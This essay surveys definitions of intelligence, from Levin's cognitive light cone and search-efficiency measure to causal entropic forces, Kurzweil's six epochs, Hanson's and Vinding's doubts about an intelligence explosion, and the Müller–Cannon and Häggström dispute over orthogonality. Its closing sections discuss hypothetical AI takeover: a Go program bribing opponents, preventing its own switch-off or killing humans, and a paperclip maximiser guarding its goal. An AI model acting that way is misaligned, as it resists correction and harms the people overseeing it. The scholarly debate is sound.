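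The other experiment fits James's definition better because the mechanism changes. A newt's kidney contains fine tubes, and a slice across one normally shows eight to ten cells arranged around a central channel. Biologists can produce newts whose cells carry extra copies of the genome. These cells are larger, but the newt is still its normal size, and fewer cells join to make the same tube. When the cells are enormous, a single cell makes the tube by bending its internal skeleton so that it wraps around a central channel, whereas normally several cells build the tube by communicating with one another.

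### The cognitive light cone

Pezzulo and Levin ask how a definition of intelligence can apply across biology and to machines "without becoming so broad as to lose explanatory power". They answer that a system must be flexible, meaning it can solve a problem in ways nobody trained it to use. They also add scalability, the capacity to take on entirely new problems and goals.

Pezzulo and Levin want researchers to test a system before deciding whether it meets these requirements, even if it is as simple as a loop that runs through a list of numbers. Such a loop may not be flexible enough to count as intelligent, but some sorting algorithms might be, since they can work around defects that their code doesn't mention. The definition can therefore exclude a system only after an experiment, and Pezzulo and Levin don't say how much flexibility is enough.

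They compare the systems that qualify by what Levin calls the *cognitive light cone*, which is the extent, in space and time, of the largest goals a system can pursue. The name is borrowed from the light cone in physics, which contains everything that could have affected an event and everything the event could affect. A goal here can be a set point that the system works to restore, such as a body temperature, and needn't be conscious.

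A bacterium's cone includes the sugar concentration around it. A single cell in an animal has goals that span a few thousandths of a millimetre and a few minutes. A group of cells in an axolotl, a kind of salamander, can have a complete limb as its goal and rebuild the limb after an injury. A person can buy sugar for a cake, or work to stabilise world food prices over the next century, a goal that extends past the person's death. The cone's dimensions needn't grow together. A honey bee, for example, can navigate over long distances while looking only a short way ahead in time.

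Pezzulo and Levin measure the cone by the goals that a system can represent and pursue, while Chis-Ciure and Levin measure it by the goals that a system can reliably achieve. People can try to keep food prices stable for a century, for example, but nobody has reliably done it. A large cone therefore shows ambition as much as ability under Pezzulo and Levin's measure.

Pezzulo and Levin describe the history of life as an expansion of these cones. When a neighbouring species becomes faster or stronger, others have to adapt, and each solution makes further ones possible. They use the example of a cook who has milk, flour and heat, and can at first make only a few things, such as flat dough and heated milk. But the dough can become bread or noodles, the milk can become yogurt, and all of these are ingredients for further dishes. They argue that life goes further because it also enters new kinds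 of problem. Single cells dealt with chemistry, groups of cells dealt with the shape of a body, and animals that had muscles and nerves dealt with movement. They call the process an "intelligence ratchet".

Unlike a ratchet, this process can reverse. In cancer, for example, cells stop working towards the whole body's goals and pursue their own much smaller ones. Pezzulo and Levin write that cones can contract, break up or become incompatible, and that a smaller scope is sometimes the intelligent response to changed circumstances. They describe a common pattern in evolution, with many exceptions, and give no rate for it.

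### Counting what a search saves

A light cone is hard to put a number on. Chis-Ciure and Levin propose a measure of intelligence that does give a number, which they call search efficiency:

K = log₁₀(cost of a random walk ÷ cost of the organism's own search)

To calculate the score, one first describes a "problem space", consisting of the states the organism could be in, the moves between them, the moves that are physically impossible, a measure of which states are better, and how far ahead the organism can look. The baseline is a random walk with the same possible moves, each requiring the same resources as before, but all equally likely. An organism that does no better than chance scores 0, and each extra point means the search uses a tenth of the resources. If a task has independent stages, these reductions multiply, so the scores add up.

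K resembles Yudkowsky's optimization power, which also compares a system with a baseline, but K depends on how efficiently the system reaches an outcome rather than on how good the outcome is.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's first case is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which follows a chemical gradient to food 100 micrometres, or ten cell lengths, away. A cell moving at random spreads out at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives a search time of 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. The paper uses a figure of about 100 seconds for a cell that follows the gradient. The amoeba is therefore 150 to 200 times more efficient than a random walk, and K is about 2.2 to 2.3. Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that another standard formula for random walks would halve the ratio.

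The 100 seconds may be too short. Elsewhere in the paper, the cell pushes out a 3-micrometre extension roughly every 15 seconds. If it advanced one full extension length each time, it would need about 500 seconds, and the ratio would be only 30 to 40. The ratio also depends on the distance to the food. If that distance doubles, a cell that moves straight ahead takes twice as long and a random walker takes four times as long, so the same amoeba's ratio doubles. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K belongs to an organism in a particular problem space rather than to the organism alone.

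The planarian result is far larger and depends far more on its assumptions. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerating barium requires the right change in ten of the 2,700 genes whose activity changed. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. A headless worm has about 100,000 stem cells, and each divides about every 30 hours. If every stem cell tried a new combination at each division, trying them all would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worm took 37 days. The ratio is about 10²¹, or a sextillion, and K is about 21. (One sentence in the paper gives the saving as "ten-billion-fold", which doesn't match this calculation.)

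They call this a very conservative estimate, and in some respects it is. It lets the random search use all the stem cells at once, and it considers only genes that turned out to change. But nobody knows that the number of genes needed is ten. The same calculation with smaller numbers gives very different scores:

| Genes that must change | Combinations | Time for a random search | K |
|---|---|---|---|
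| 2 | 3.6 million | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 billion | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 |

If two genes were enough, the worm would hardly do better than chance. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If one in every million combinations worked, K would fall from 21 to about 15.

A high score doesn't require a clever method, either. Suppose each of the ten genes helps a little by itself. The stem cells could then test all 2,700 genes separately in one 30-hour round, keep the best change and repeat. This crude procedure would finish ten rounds in less than 13 days and beat the worm. A random walk is so inefficient that almost any method that responds to feedback will score highly against it.

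Chis-Ciure and Levin anticipate the complaint that organisms obviously beat blind search. They reply that a number lets researchers compare species and test claims that were previously too vague to refute. They also admit that K is "only as good as the null model". For a patch of brain with 10,000 neurons, the random walk could be over connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of nerve signals, and each choice gives a different score. They think K has the advantage of forcing researchers to state such choices openly.

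They write that cognition may begin below the level of the cell, with molecular networks or materials, and they describe simulated gene networks that can be trained like Pavlov's dogs. At first, activating one input has no effect on a certain output. After the simulation repeatedly activates that input together with a second one that does affect the output, the first input works alone. But they don't calculate K for these networks or any other non-living system. Both of their worked examples are organisms, and their conclusion is about living systems "from single cells to complex organisms". The formula isn't limited to living systems, though, so whether an electron also qualifies as intelligent under it depends on what one counts as a goal and a search.

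### The dispute over cognition without brains

Several critics think that Levin's programme stretches psychological words so far that their meaning changes. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, the philosopher Fred Adams accuses its supporters of equivocating on "learning", "memory" and "decision-making". Cells and plants adapt to information, but Adams thinks that cognition proper needs representations that are about something, present it in a particular way, and can be wrong. The second requirement is what allows someone to believe that the morning star is bright without believing the same of the evening star, although both are Venus.

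Levin's main evidence against Adams comes from planarians again. When a normal worm's head and tail are cut off, the middle regrows one head. Researchers can alter the pattern of voltages in the worm's tissues with a drug that lets ions through cell membranes. The treated worm still has one head and looks normal, but when it is cut, the middle grows two heads, and it does so again after later cuts. Chis-Ciure and Levin call the voltage pattern a memory of how many heads to build after a future injury, which can differ from the number the worm has now. They add that growing tissues can misread such patterns and produce abnormal bodies, which would be a kind of error.

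The experiment partly meets Adams's demands. The pattern is about something that doesn't yet exist, and it can differ from the actual body. It's much less clear that the pattern presents two heads in one way rather than another, as a belief about the morning star presents Venus as the morning star rather than the evening star. A thermostat also stores a temperature that the room doesn't yet have, but few people would say that it thinks about the temperature.

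The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects to what she calls a "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions". Biologists identify a trait partly by its evolutionary history and by the structures that carry it out. On her view, assigning the same mental function to a mammal and a bacterium because they behave alike ignores both. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that their method ties each claim to a particular species, since they take the costs, physical limits and time scales from measurements of its cells. These measurements answer part of the objection by making the amoeba's score specific to amoebas, but they don't show that an amoeba's search and a mammal's are the same trait.

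Levin's more general reply is that claims about minds are really claims about which tools work. Calling a tissue intelligent means predicting that methods from behavioural science, such as training it or changing its set points, will work better than treating it as a mere mechanism. Different observers may find different descriptions useful, and the test is whether a description leads to discoveries. The two-headed worms are good evidence that this approach is productive, but a description can be productive without being literally true. Biologists have learned a great deal by describing genes as selfish, without believing that genes have motives.

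Some of the evidence is also in doubt. Loy and colleagues reviewed experiments that tried to train single-celled organisms as Pavlov trained dogs, and found clear limitations and some results that other researchers could not repeat. Chis-Ciure and Levin welcome the correction and remain optimistic. They also concede that a high K does not automatically count as cognition in Adams's demanding sense, so their measure could be sound even if Adams is right about what the word means.

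### Forces that keep options open

Levin's examples are living things, which evolved goals such as survival. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer try to derive intelligent behaviour from physics without specifying a goal. They propose that a system behaves intelligently when something pushes it towards states from which many different futures are possible.

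They measure the variety of futures by their entropy. Suppose that a system could follow several paths over a period τ, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The entropy of the paths is

S = −k × (p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which only sets the units. With eight equally likely paths, S is 2.08k. With two it is 0.69k. (The paper uses an integral, because a real system has infinitely many paths.) The *causal entropic force* is the gradient of S multiplied by a constant that sets its strength, so it pushes the system in the direction in which S rises fastest. The force is zero if τ is zero, if the system's dynamics are the same everywhere, or if chance plays no part.

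Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated this force in four simple systems. In one, a particle in a box moved to the centre, where it had the most room to move. In another, a cart swung a hanging pole up and balanced it, because an upright pole can easily fall to any angle.

The third simulation imitated tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. The force acted on a large disk, which represented the animal. One small disk lay inside a tube too narrow for the large disk to enter, and another lay outside. The large disk knocked the outer disk into the tube, where it knocked the inner disk free. The large disk could then push the freed disk around, which opened up more possible futures. In the fourth simulation, two disks in separate compartments pulled on opposite ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach.

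Wissner-Gross called this work "a grand unified theory of intelligence" and said that the software "self-determines what its own objective is", according to Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013). On his account, trying to control the future produces intelligence, which reverses the usual story in which machines become intelligent and then try to take control. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* therefore presented the theory as an explanation of how a world-dominating superintelligence might arise.

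The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the work in the *New Yorker*. The science writer Philip Ball at first defended it, then partly changed his mind. Ball (2013) reports in *Stuck in the middle again* that Marcus and Davis called the physics "made up" because real particles don't behave as if they could look ahead. Ball thinks this is unfair, since physicists often learn by asking what would happen under a different law. Davis attributed the disagreement to their disciplines. A physicist may admire one short equation that produces something like intelligence, whereas AI researchers want theories that explain or compute a lot, and "care very little about parsimony".

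Ball was much less impressed by a promotional video for Entropica, the start-up that Wissner-Gross founded on the idea. The video showed the software commanding a fleet of ships and included a claim that it could make money trading stocks without being told to. Ball couldn't tell whether the software had made real money or only done reasonably well in a simple simulation. He concluded that the work was so far only an interesting piece of exploratory physics.

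The large disk isn't an animal and doesn't want food. A commenter on the forum post *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* argued that the researchers had run the simulation first and afterwards labelled the disks as a hand, a tool and a piece of food. The commenter added that much of the intelligence lies in choosing which quantity to maximise. This is a fair objection to Wissner-Gross's remark about objectives, because the programmers did give the system an objective, which was to keep its options open. It solves a problem only if the solution happens to increase those options. A surgeon sometimes has to commit to one irreversible operation, which this force would tend to resist. Another commenter noted that Daniel Polani and colleagues had studied an almost identical idea, "empowerment", for years.

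In *Comment*, Kappen (2013) raises the more basic problem that the force should be zero in the simplest simulations. If time passes in small steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropy added at each step. When the random jostling is equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount wherever the particle is. A walker who tosses a coin before every step has eight equally likely routes after three tosses, whether the walk starts in the middle of a field or near its edge. If the entropy S is the same at every starting point, it has no gradient and there is no force.

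Walls could change this if they absorbed the particle and cut some routes short, but Kappen argues that the behaviour would then come entirely from the walls. The walls in Wissner-Gross and Freer's paper instead make the particle bounce, which only turns each route into its mirror image. Kappen concedes that the tool and cooperation results might still hold if some variables in those systems are hidden, a condition the paper doesn't mention. If Kappen is right, the equation doesn't explain why the particle moved to the centre or why the cart balanced its pole.

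### Kurzweil's six epochs

The inventor Ray Kurzweil combines a forecast about AI with a continuum that starts in nonliving matter. "The Six Epochs", the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), divides the history of the universe into six stages. Each stage uses the previous stage's information-processing methods to create something new.

| Epoch | Where the information is, or what happens to it |
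|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | In the structure of atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | In DNA |
| 3. Brains | In patterns of neural activity |
| 4. Technology | In the designs of hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Technology masters the methods of biology, including those of the brain |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Intelligence spreads from Earth through matter and energy everywhere |

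Kurzweil thinks we are in the fourth epoch. The Singularity, his name for a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, begins with the fifth. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) dates it to about 2045, when he expects people to have extended their minds millions of times over by connecting their brains to computers. In the sixth epoch, intelligence turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as much as possible, as it spreads. Kurzweil says that how fast it spreads depends on whether anything can travel faster than light. He also thinks there is probably a limit to how much intelligence the universe can support.

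One of his two kinds of evidence that the process is speeding up is a chart of milestones. By his reckoning, two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. He also combined fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration, which answers the charge that he picked events to suit the theory. But everyone who wrote those lists lived near the end of the period they cover, and people tend to divide the recent past more finely than the distant past. A scholar in 1500 might well have drawn a similar curve that ended with the printing press.

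The other evidence, about computers, is much firmer. Kurzweil calculates that in 2023 a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the earlier book came out, after adjusting for inflation. Mammal brains, by comparison, grew by at most about a cubic inch every 100,000 years. He explains the trend by what he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design. This is close to Good's argument, except that people and their tools do the designing together from the start.

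In Kurzweil's first epoch, atoms hold information, but he doesn't claim that they are intelligent. Intelligence first appears in his account in the third epoch, with brains, when early animals began to recognise patterns. He still describes most of the universe as "dumb" matter (the quotation marks are his) until the sixth. He says that the milestone charts show exponential growth in order and complexity.

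## The objection that a broad definition supports no claim about growth

The more things a word covers, the less we learn when a writer applies it to something. Several critics of the intelligence explosion use this point to argue that if "intelligence" means nearly anything that helps anyone get what they want, there is no reason to expect it to grow as one thing, let alone explosively.

### Hanson's betterness explosion

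In June 2011 Robin Hanson, the economist who had raised the problem of wealth with Yudkowsky, made the objection by replacing "intelligence" with "betterness". Suppose somebody discovers a general theory of betterness. They use it to make better tea, cars and cities, and also to become better at theorising, which gives them a better theory of betterness. After enough rounds they can improve anything at will. Nobody worries about this, because the things people call better have little in common except that someone prefers them, and whatever improves a cup of tea is unlikely to improve a car. Hanson thought that a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be much like one of betterness. He allowed that such theories could exist, but doubted that they would give anyone great power.

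In *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether the people who start an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did. Hanson relied on studies of innovation in which economists found that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Innovations useful in many fields are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. "Intelligence" covers "basically all mental tasks", so on this view a single insight that greatly improved all of it would be a very unusual innovation.

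Hanson expects superintelligences to exist, and he thinks their abilities will come mainly from huge amounts of knowledge and computing power. But he doubts there will be a *local* explosion, in which one AI and a small team start with tiny resources by world standards, find a big innovation in software design and race ahead of everyone else. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a later description of this scenario from Hanson's book.

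A commenter on the betterness essay replied that the comparison fails because many mental skills may share a mechanism, while no single mechanism underlies everything good. Similarly, stronger lungs help with activities as different as running, swimming and singing.

Some everyday evidence suggests a shared mechanism. A commenter on XiXiDu's online post *The Futility of Intelligence* points out that a dog would make a terrible general even if someone read it Clausewitz's *On War*. The dog would be just as bad at chess, mathematics and cooking. Humans can't have evolved a separate part of the brain for chess or submarine warfare, so something more general must explain why they beat dogs at both. Yudkowsky similarly argued in the debate that there aren't twenty species that each excel at a different aspect of intelligence. He added that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well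 on others, though he called this "pretty weak evidence".

Hanson had other explanations. Scores on different tests might rise together because people with one talent tend to have children with people who have another, or because some feature of brain chemistry affects every task. He thought humans had overtaken chimpanzees by accumulating culture, with the help of language and free hands. Culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough to support it, so a gradual change in brains could look like a sudden leap.

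The commenters' reply defeats the analogy, since a swimmer whose lungs improve is no better at designing lungs, but it doesn't establish that there will be an explosion. Large language models, which came later, give each side some support. One kind of program now writes software, essays and mathematical proofs, which suggests that many mental skills share a mechanism. But it gained those skills from an enormous quantity of text, which fits Hanson's prediction that content would matter more than design.

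The strength of his comparison also depends on what "intelligence" means. If it means the ability to achieve goals, it includes money, muscles and good roads, and a theory of it would be close to a theory of betterness. Cognitive abilities are a much narrower group, and it is far more plausible that they have a common cause.

### Companies and descendants

In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023), Hanania asked Hanson for the weakest link in the case for an intelligence explosion. Hanson answered that any ordinary corporation is already "a superintelligence of sorts", since it can do far more than any individual. Corporations also improve themselves, but not very fast. People already use code to improve both code and warehouses wherever this is profitable. Current growth already reflects these improvements, so anyone who predicts much faster growth has to say what will suddenly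 become easier.

He added that places and companies already differ in how much intelligence they contain, yet a fund that bought shares in the smartest companies wouldn't beat other funds. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the share price of a company known to have unusually clever staff already reflects that. The fund would earn ordinary returns even if cleverness were the main cause of the companies' success.

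The comparison with corporations is better, but it is also incomplete. A corporation gets more done by hiring more people, who think no faster than before, whereas Yudkowsky's case for an intelligence explosion depends on machines that can improve the thinking itself.

Hanson had earlier tried removing AI from the argument. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he took a passage in which Muehlhauser and Salamon warn of machines that surpass people in manufacturing, science, charisma and strategy, and replaced the words for machines with "descendants". The warning still made sense. He concluded that it hardly matters whether our descendants are machines or "biological meat", or whether their power comes from intelligence or physical strength. The danger, he argued, is that they may be more capable than us and want different things. Parents have always faced some of this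 danger, and faster change makes it worse.

The person who reposted the response objected that we could also call a nuclear weapon our descendant, but we wouldn't adopt the same policies for it as for our children. This is a good reason not to treat machines as just another generation. The objection doesn't affect Hanson's other point, that the worry is about capability and values. But if the worry doesn't depend on the word "intelligence", then Hanson's betterness argument that the word is too broad doesn't remove it.

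### Intelligence as an explanation

*The Futility of Intelligence*, by the pseudonymous XiXiDu, proposes testing whether the word "intelligence" is empty in a claim by replacing it with "magic". One example is the claim that an AI will use its superior intelligence to gain vast powers within weeks. If the claim predicts exactly as much after the replacement, "intelligence" explained nothing in it.

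One reply is to compare "intelligent" with "fast". If we learn that a cheetah won a race because it was fast, we can rule out a head start or lazy opponents. Likewise, if we learn that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent, we can rule out larger armies, better weapons and luck.

A second commenter answered that it is hard to tell skill from luck. One in sixteen ordinary generals will win four even battles in a row. Suppose one general in a hundred is a genius who wins every even battle, and the others win half of theirs. If a hundred generals fight four even battles each, about seven will have perfect records, and only one of them will be a genius. To identify the genius, we need other evidence of ability, such as how well each general plays war games.

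A cheetah's speed can explain why it won a race because we can measure its speed beforehand. Intelligence can explain a victory in the same way if it means cognitive abilities that we can test beforehand. If it instead refers to the ability to achieve goals by any means, it includes larger armies and better weapons, so attributing a victory to intelligence no longer rules them out as the cause.

### Cognitive abilities as one tool among many

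Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who has written a book on intelligence, thinks that arguments for an AI takeover often define intelligence as goal-achieving ability and then go on to discuss cognitive abilities. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, criticises an essay by Lukas Gloor that adopts Legg and Hutter's definition. The argument he objects to has three steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and whoever has the most of it is likely to shape the future.
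2. AI researchers are making machines more intelligent.
3. So these machines are likely to shape the future.

The second step is plainly true of cognitive abilities, but the first is about the ability to achieve goals. Vinding calls this a motte and bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a safer one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one.

If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would be no faster, and they would have no more energy than the day before. They might soon design better machines, but Vinding points out that most engines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. A machine at 40 percent can double its efficiency only once, and one at 15 percent only twice. People could build more machines instead, but that also takes energy and materials. Vinding adds that computing power has grown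 exponentially for decades while economic growth has stayed fairly stable or slowed a little.

These limits matter less for some goals than for others. A new drug can save millions of lives even if power plants become no more efficient. But good thinking alone often isn't enough, as with the shipwrecked surgeon.

Vinding applies the same distinction to human history in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*. The conversation, between Gloor and Tobias Baumann, began with the claim that intelligence is our only advantage over lions. Vinding replies that a clever head without arms or legs would not escape a lion. People needed upright posture, vocal cords, skilful hands and a brain that could absorb culture to develop the tools that now keep lions away. In his view, cognitive abilities are themselves a set of tools, with no "special intelligence thing" behind them.

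Vinding accepts that differences in IQ have large effects and that one number can summarise a good deal about a person's mind. He compares that number to a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what it produces. GDP also predicts a lot, but it depends on many things, from harvests to courts, and leaves out a great deal. Nobody expects a country's GDP to explode once it passes a certain level. Vinding even thinks that world GDP is a better guide than IQ to how well a randomly chosen person can achieve a wide variety of goals.

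The comparison with GDP shows that a useful summary number needn't have a single cause, but it doesn't rule out the number starting to rise much faster. Vinding himself notes that the growth rate of the world economy has jumped in the past, and some economists think it will do so again. To judge whether GDP will surge, one has to look at what produces it, and the same goes for intelligence.

In the conversation that Vinding answers, one speaker argued that cognitive ability differs from other tools because its purpose is to make the most of them all. A scalpel can't help make a better car, but a good engineer can improve the car, the scalpel and the factory that makes both. If so, tools would amplify any advantage in intelligence, and a clever machine could more easily take over a technologically advanced society.

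Vinding replies that the influence runs both ways, since people think better with writing, computers and good teachers. He also says that the tools people need depend on which abilities they lack, so a mathematician with poor social skills needs different help from a charming person who can't do algebra. And in an advanced society, everyone else has powerful tools too, so a machine has more to master before it can take over.

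The benefit of better cognition depends on what else is scarce. If a building site has one bricklayer and ten architects, an eleventh architect won't get the house built any sooner. A brilliant architect might think of a way to build without bricks, and this possibility is the strongest argument for treating cognition as special. But that would be a discovery about building, and someone would still have to make it and then get the materials.

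Vinding expects shortages like this to limit self-improving machines. He cites the software engineer Ramez Naam, who describes how Intel uses its fastest chips to design faster ones. This is a real feedback loop, but Intel's growth has slowed as the company has become larger. Replacing the human engineers with machines would remove one bottleneck, but Vinding thinks that even a million times as many software designers would soon run into others, such as energy and hardware production.

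Vinding also objects to calling humans more intelligent than chimpanzees without saying in what respect, because chimpanzees do better at some mental tasks. *Book Review* (2020), a review of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, answers a similar claim by the writer Kevin Kelly. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees. Yet people keep chimpanzees in zoos. A machine could likewise be worse than us at some tasks and still gain control if it were better at the tasks that matter for control. Vinding asks which tasks those are, and we can't tell from the word "intelligence".

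### What machine tools had that intelligence lacks

Claims about growth are easier to judge when the thing that grows has a unit of measurement. A machine-learning researcher who reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2016 used machine tools as an example. Engineers long ago built tools that could make other tools, and the new ones were more precise than anything people could make by hand. The reviewer called this a technological singularity because the tools had surpassed human abilities by improving on themselves. But the improvement had a limit, because nobody can cut metal with infinite precision.

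The reviewer complained that because Bostrom never defines intelligence, nobody can discuss it the way engineers discuss precision. Engineers measure precision by tolerance, which is how far a finished part may differ from its intended size. If a workshop's tolerance shrinks from a tenth of a millimetre to a hundredth, everyone can agree that its work is ten times more precise.

That isn't quite right. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes a 2012 paper in which Bostrom takes intelligence to be roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning". In *Superintelligence* he says he means something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (working out what actions would bring about a given result). This is narrower than Legg and Hutter's wording because it doesn't count having a billion dollars as intelligence. But it comes in a chapter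 about what superintelligent machines might want, well after the chapter on how fast they might improve. It also has no unit, so while one lathe can be ten times more precise than another, it isn't clear what it would mean for one machine to plan ten times better than another.

The reviewer defined intelligence as using information to make decisions that save energy in a given task. Suppose a courier normally burns ten litres of fuel on a round, but after studying a map makes the same deliveries with eight. The courier's intelligence saved two litres. This definition does have a unit, energy, and it doesn't count a more efficient engine as intelligence. However, it applies to one task at a time, and there is no obvious way to add fuel saved on deliveries to energy saved in proving theorems.

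It also sets an upper limit, because the courier can't save more than ten litres. That limit comes from the definition and is weak evidence about what machines will be able to do, just as the proof about Kolmogorov complexity was weak evidence about an intelligence explosion.

The reviewer had a better argument for a limit. Planning requires prediction, and small errors in a forecast grow the further ahead one looks, as in weather forecasting. Reducing those errors can take exponentially more computing power, so beyond a certain time even a very powerful machine's predictions are mostly guesswork. This is a reason to expect intelligence to level off somewhere. But Good had also allowed for a ceiling, and the reviewer agreed with Bostrom that the limit is probably far above the human level, which would leave room for superintelligence.

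The reviewer also doubted that a machine could beat people at everything. By rough estimates, a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second but communicates only about 100 bits per second, a ratio of ten trillion to one. For an ordinary computer, the ratio was about ten to one. People may have developed their emotional skills because they can share so little of what they think and have to guess the rest. If so, a machine that communicates freely might never develop them. But Bostrom's definition allows for a few exceptions, and it concerns performance, so a machine could still qualify by predicting people's feelings in some other way.

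### Two senses in one argument

Bostrom thus defines superintelligence by performance in nearly every domain, and intelligence by skill at finding means to ends. Müller and Cannon think that the usual argument for fearing AI needs both senses and fails as a result. They set it out as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
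3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, a risk of human extinction.

Müller and Cannon call the first premise the singularity claim. The second is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom treats intelligence and final goals as being like the two axes of a graph, where an agent's position on one leaves its position on the other open. A superintelligence could therefore want nothing except to count grains of sand or make paperclips. Müller and Cannon take "almost" to exclude paradoxical cases, such as a goal of becoming less intelligent.

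Yudkowsky defends the thesis by describing how one might build such an agent. Suppose a machine can work out how many paperclips would result from any action. This is a factual question, so the machine could answer it without wanting paperclips. If the answers are then used to control motors so that the machine always takes the action that leads to the most paperclips, the result is an agent that seeks paperclips. The better it is at the factual question, the more powerful it will be. This shows that such an agent is possible in principle, but not that engineers are likely to build one.

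Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise needs *general intelligence*, which is like human intelligence but greater. Programs such as AlphaZero play Go far better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to find ways to win outside the game, such as bribing its opponent or preventing anyone from switching it off. Müller and Cannon call this stepping outside the frame of the problem.

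The second premise needs only *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a goal that someone else has supplied. Those who raise the objection think a generally intelligent machine could do more. People sometimes examine their goals, decide they are bad and give them up. A person brought up to maximise paperclips might well do this, and a machine that surpassed people in almost every kind of thinking should be able to as well.

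| Sense of "intelligence" | Could it escape control and threaten everyone? | Could it go with any goal? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Yes | Doubtful, since it may rethink its goals |
| Instrumental | Doubtful, since it may never leave its frame | Yes |

If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the argument is an equivocation and the conclusion doesn't follow. Müller and Cannon add that treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't fix this, because the second premise would then be true only of that part. If both premises use the same sense, one of them is false or at least unsupported.

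To illustrate the problem, Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program and list thoughts it might have. According to the usual argument, it can realise that robbing a bank would pay for a bribe, and that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. But it apparently can't realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. Müller and Cannon see no reason why its insights should stop there.

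They consider two ways to rescue the argument. One is to say that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to discover. The other is to say that the machine might see what is right and still have no motive to do it. They think each adds a controversial claim about ethics that writers on AI risk have not properly defended. They also say that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and that they may have missed a sound version of the argument.

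### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied a few months later in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In his view, if an AI is good enough at finding ways to make paperclips, it will find the ones that involve taking over the world.

He agrees that a superintelligence could think about its final goals, since people can. He doesn't know how often it would, and suspects this may depend on its design. But he thinks it would rarely change them. Suppose an AI has the goal of maximising paperclips and considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the standard it already has, the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it wouldn't change.

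There are exceptions. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maximiser agrees because giving up its goal is the best way to get paperclips.

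Häggström answers the list of thoughts by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible". It can mean that the machine can consider whether a claim is true, or that the machine can come to believe it. A superintelligence can consider any claim that a person can. But greater intelligence makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "better" just means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping a promise is always better than breaking one is also false, and an intelligent Go program would reject it.

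One can object that this isn't what people mean by "better". Häggström therefore offers a second answer, which doesn't depend on redefining the word. Suppose "bad" means reducing the total of pleasure minus suffering. The machine may well agree that killing everyone would be bad in this sense and still not care, because its goal is to win at Go.

He admits that his reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that knowing them would make the agent act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Even then, people might not be safe. If the moral truth were that pleasure should be maximized, a superintelligence might replace us with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

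### What survives the reply

Häggström's reply is right on its most important point, that being able to think about a goal is different from having a reason to change it. Müller and Cannon's own example supports him. They compare instrumental intelligence with a foot soldier and general intelligence with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general thinks beyond the battle but still wants to win the war. An AI could likewise consider every possible means, including bribery and murder, without ever doubting its final goal.

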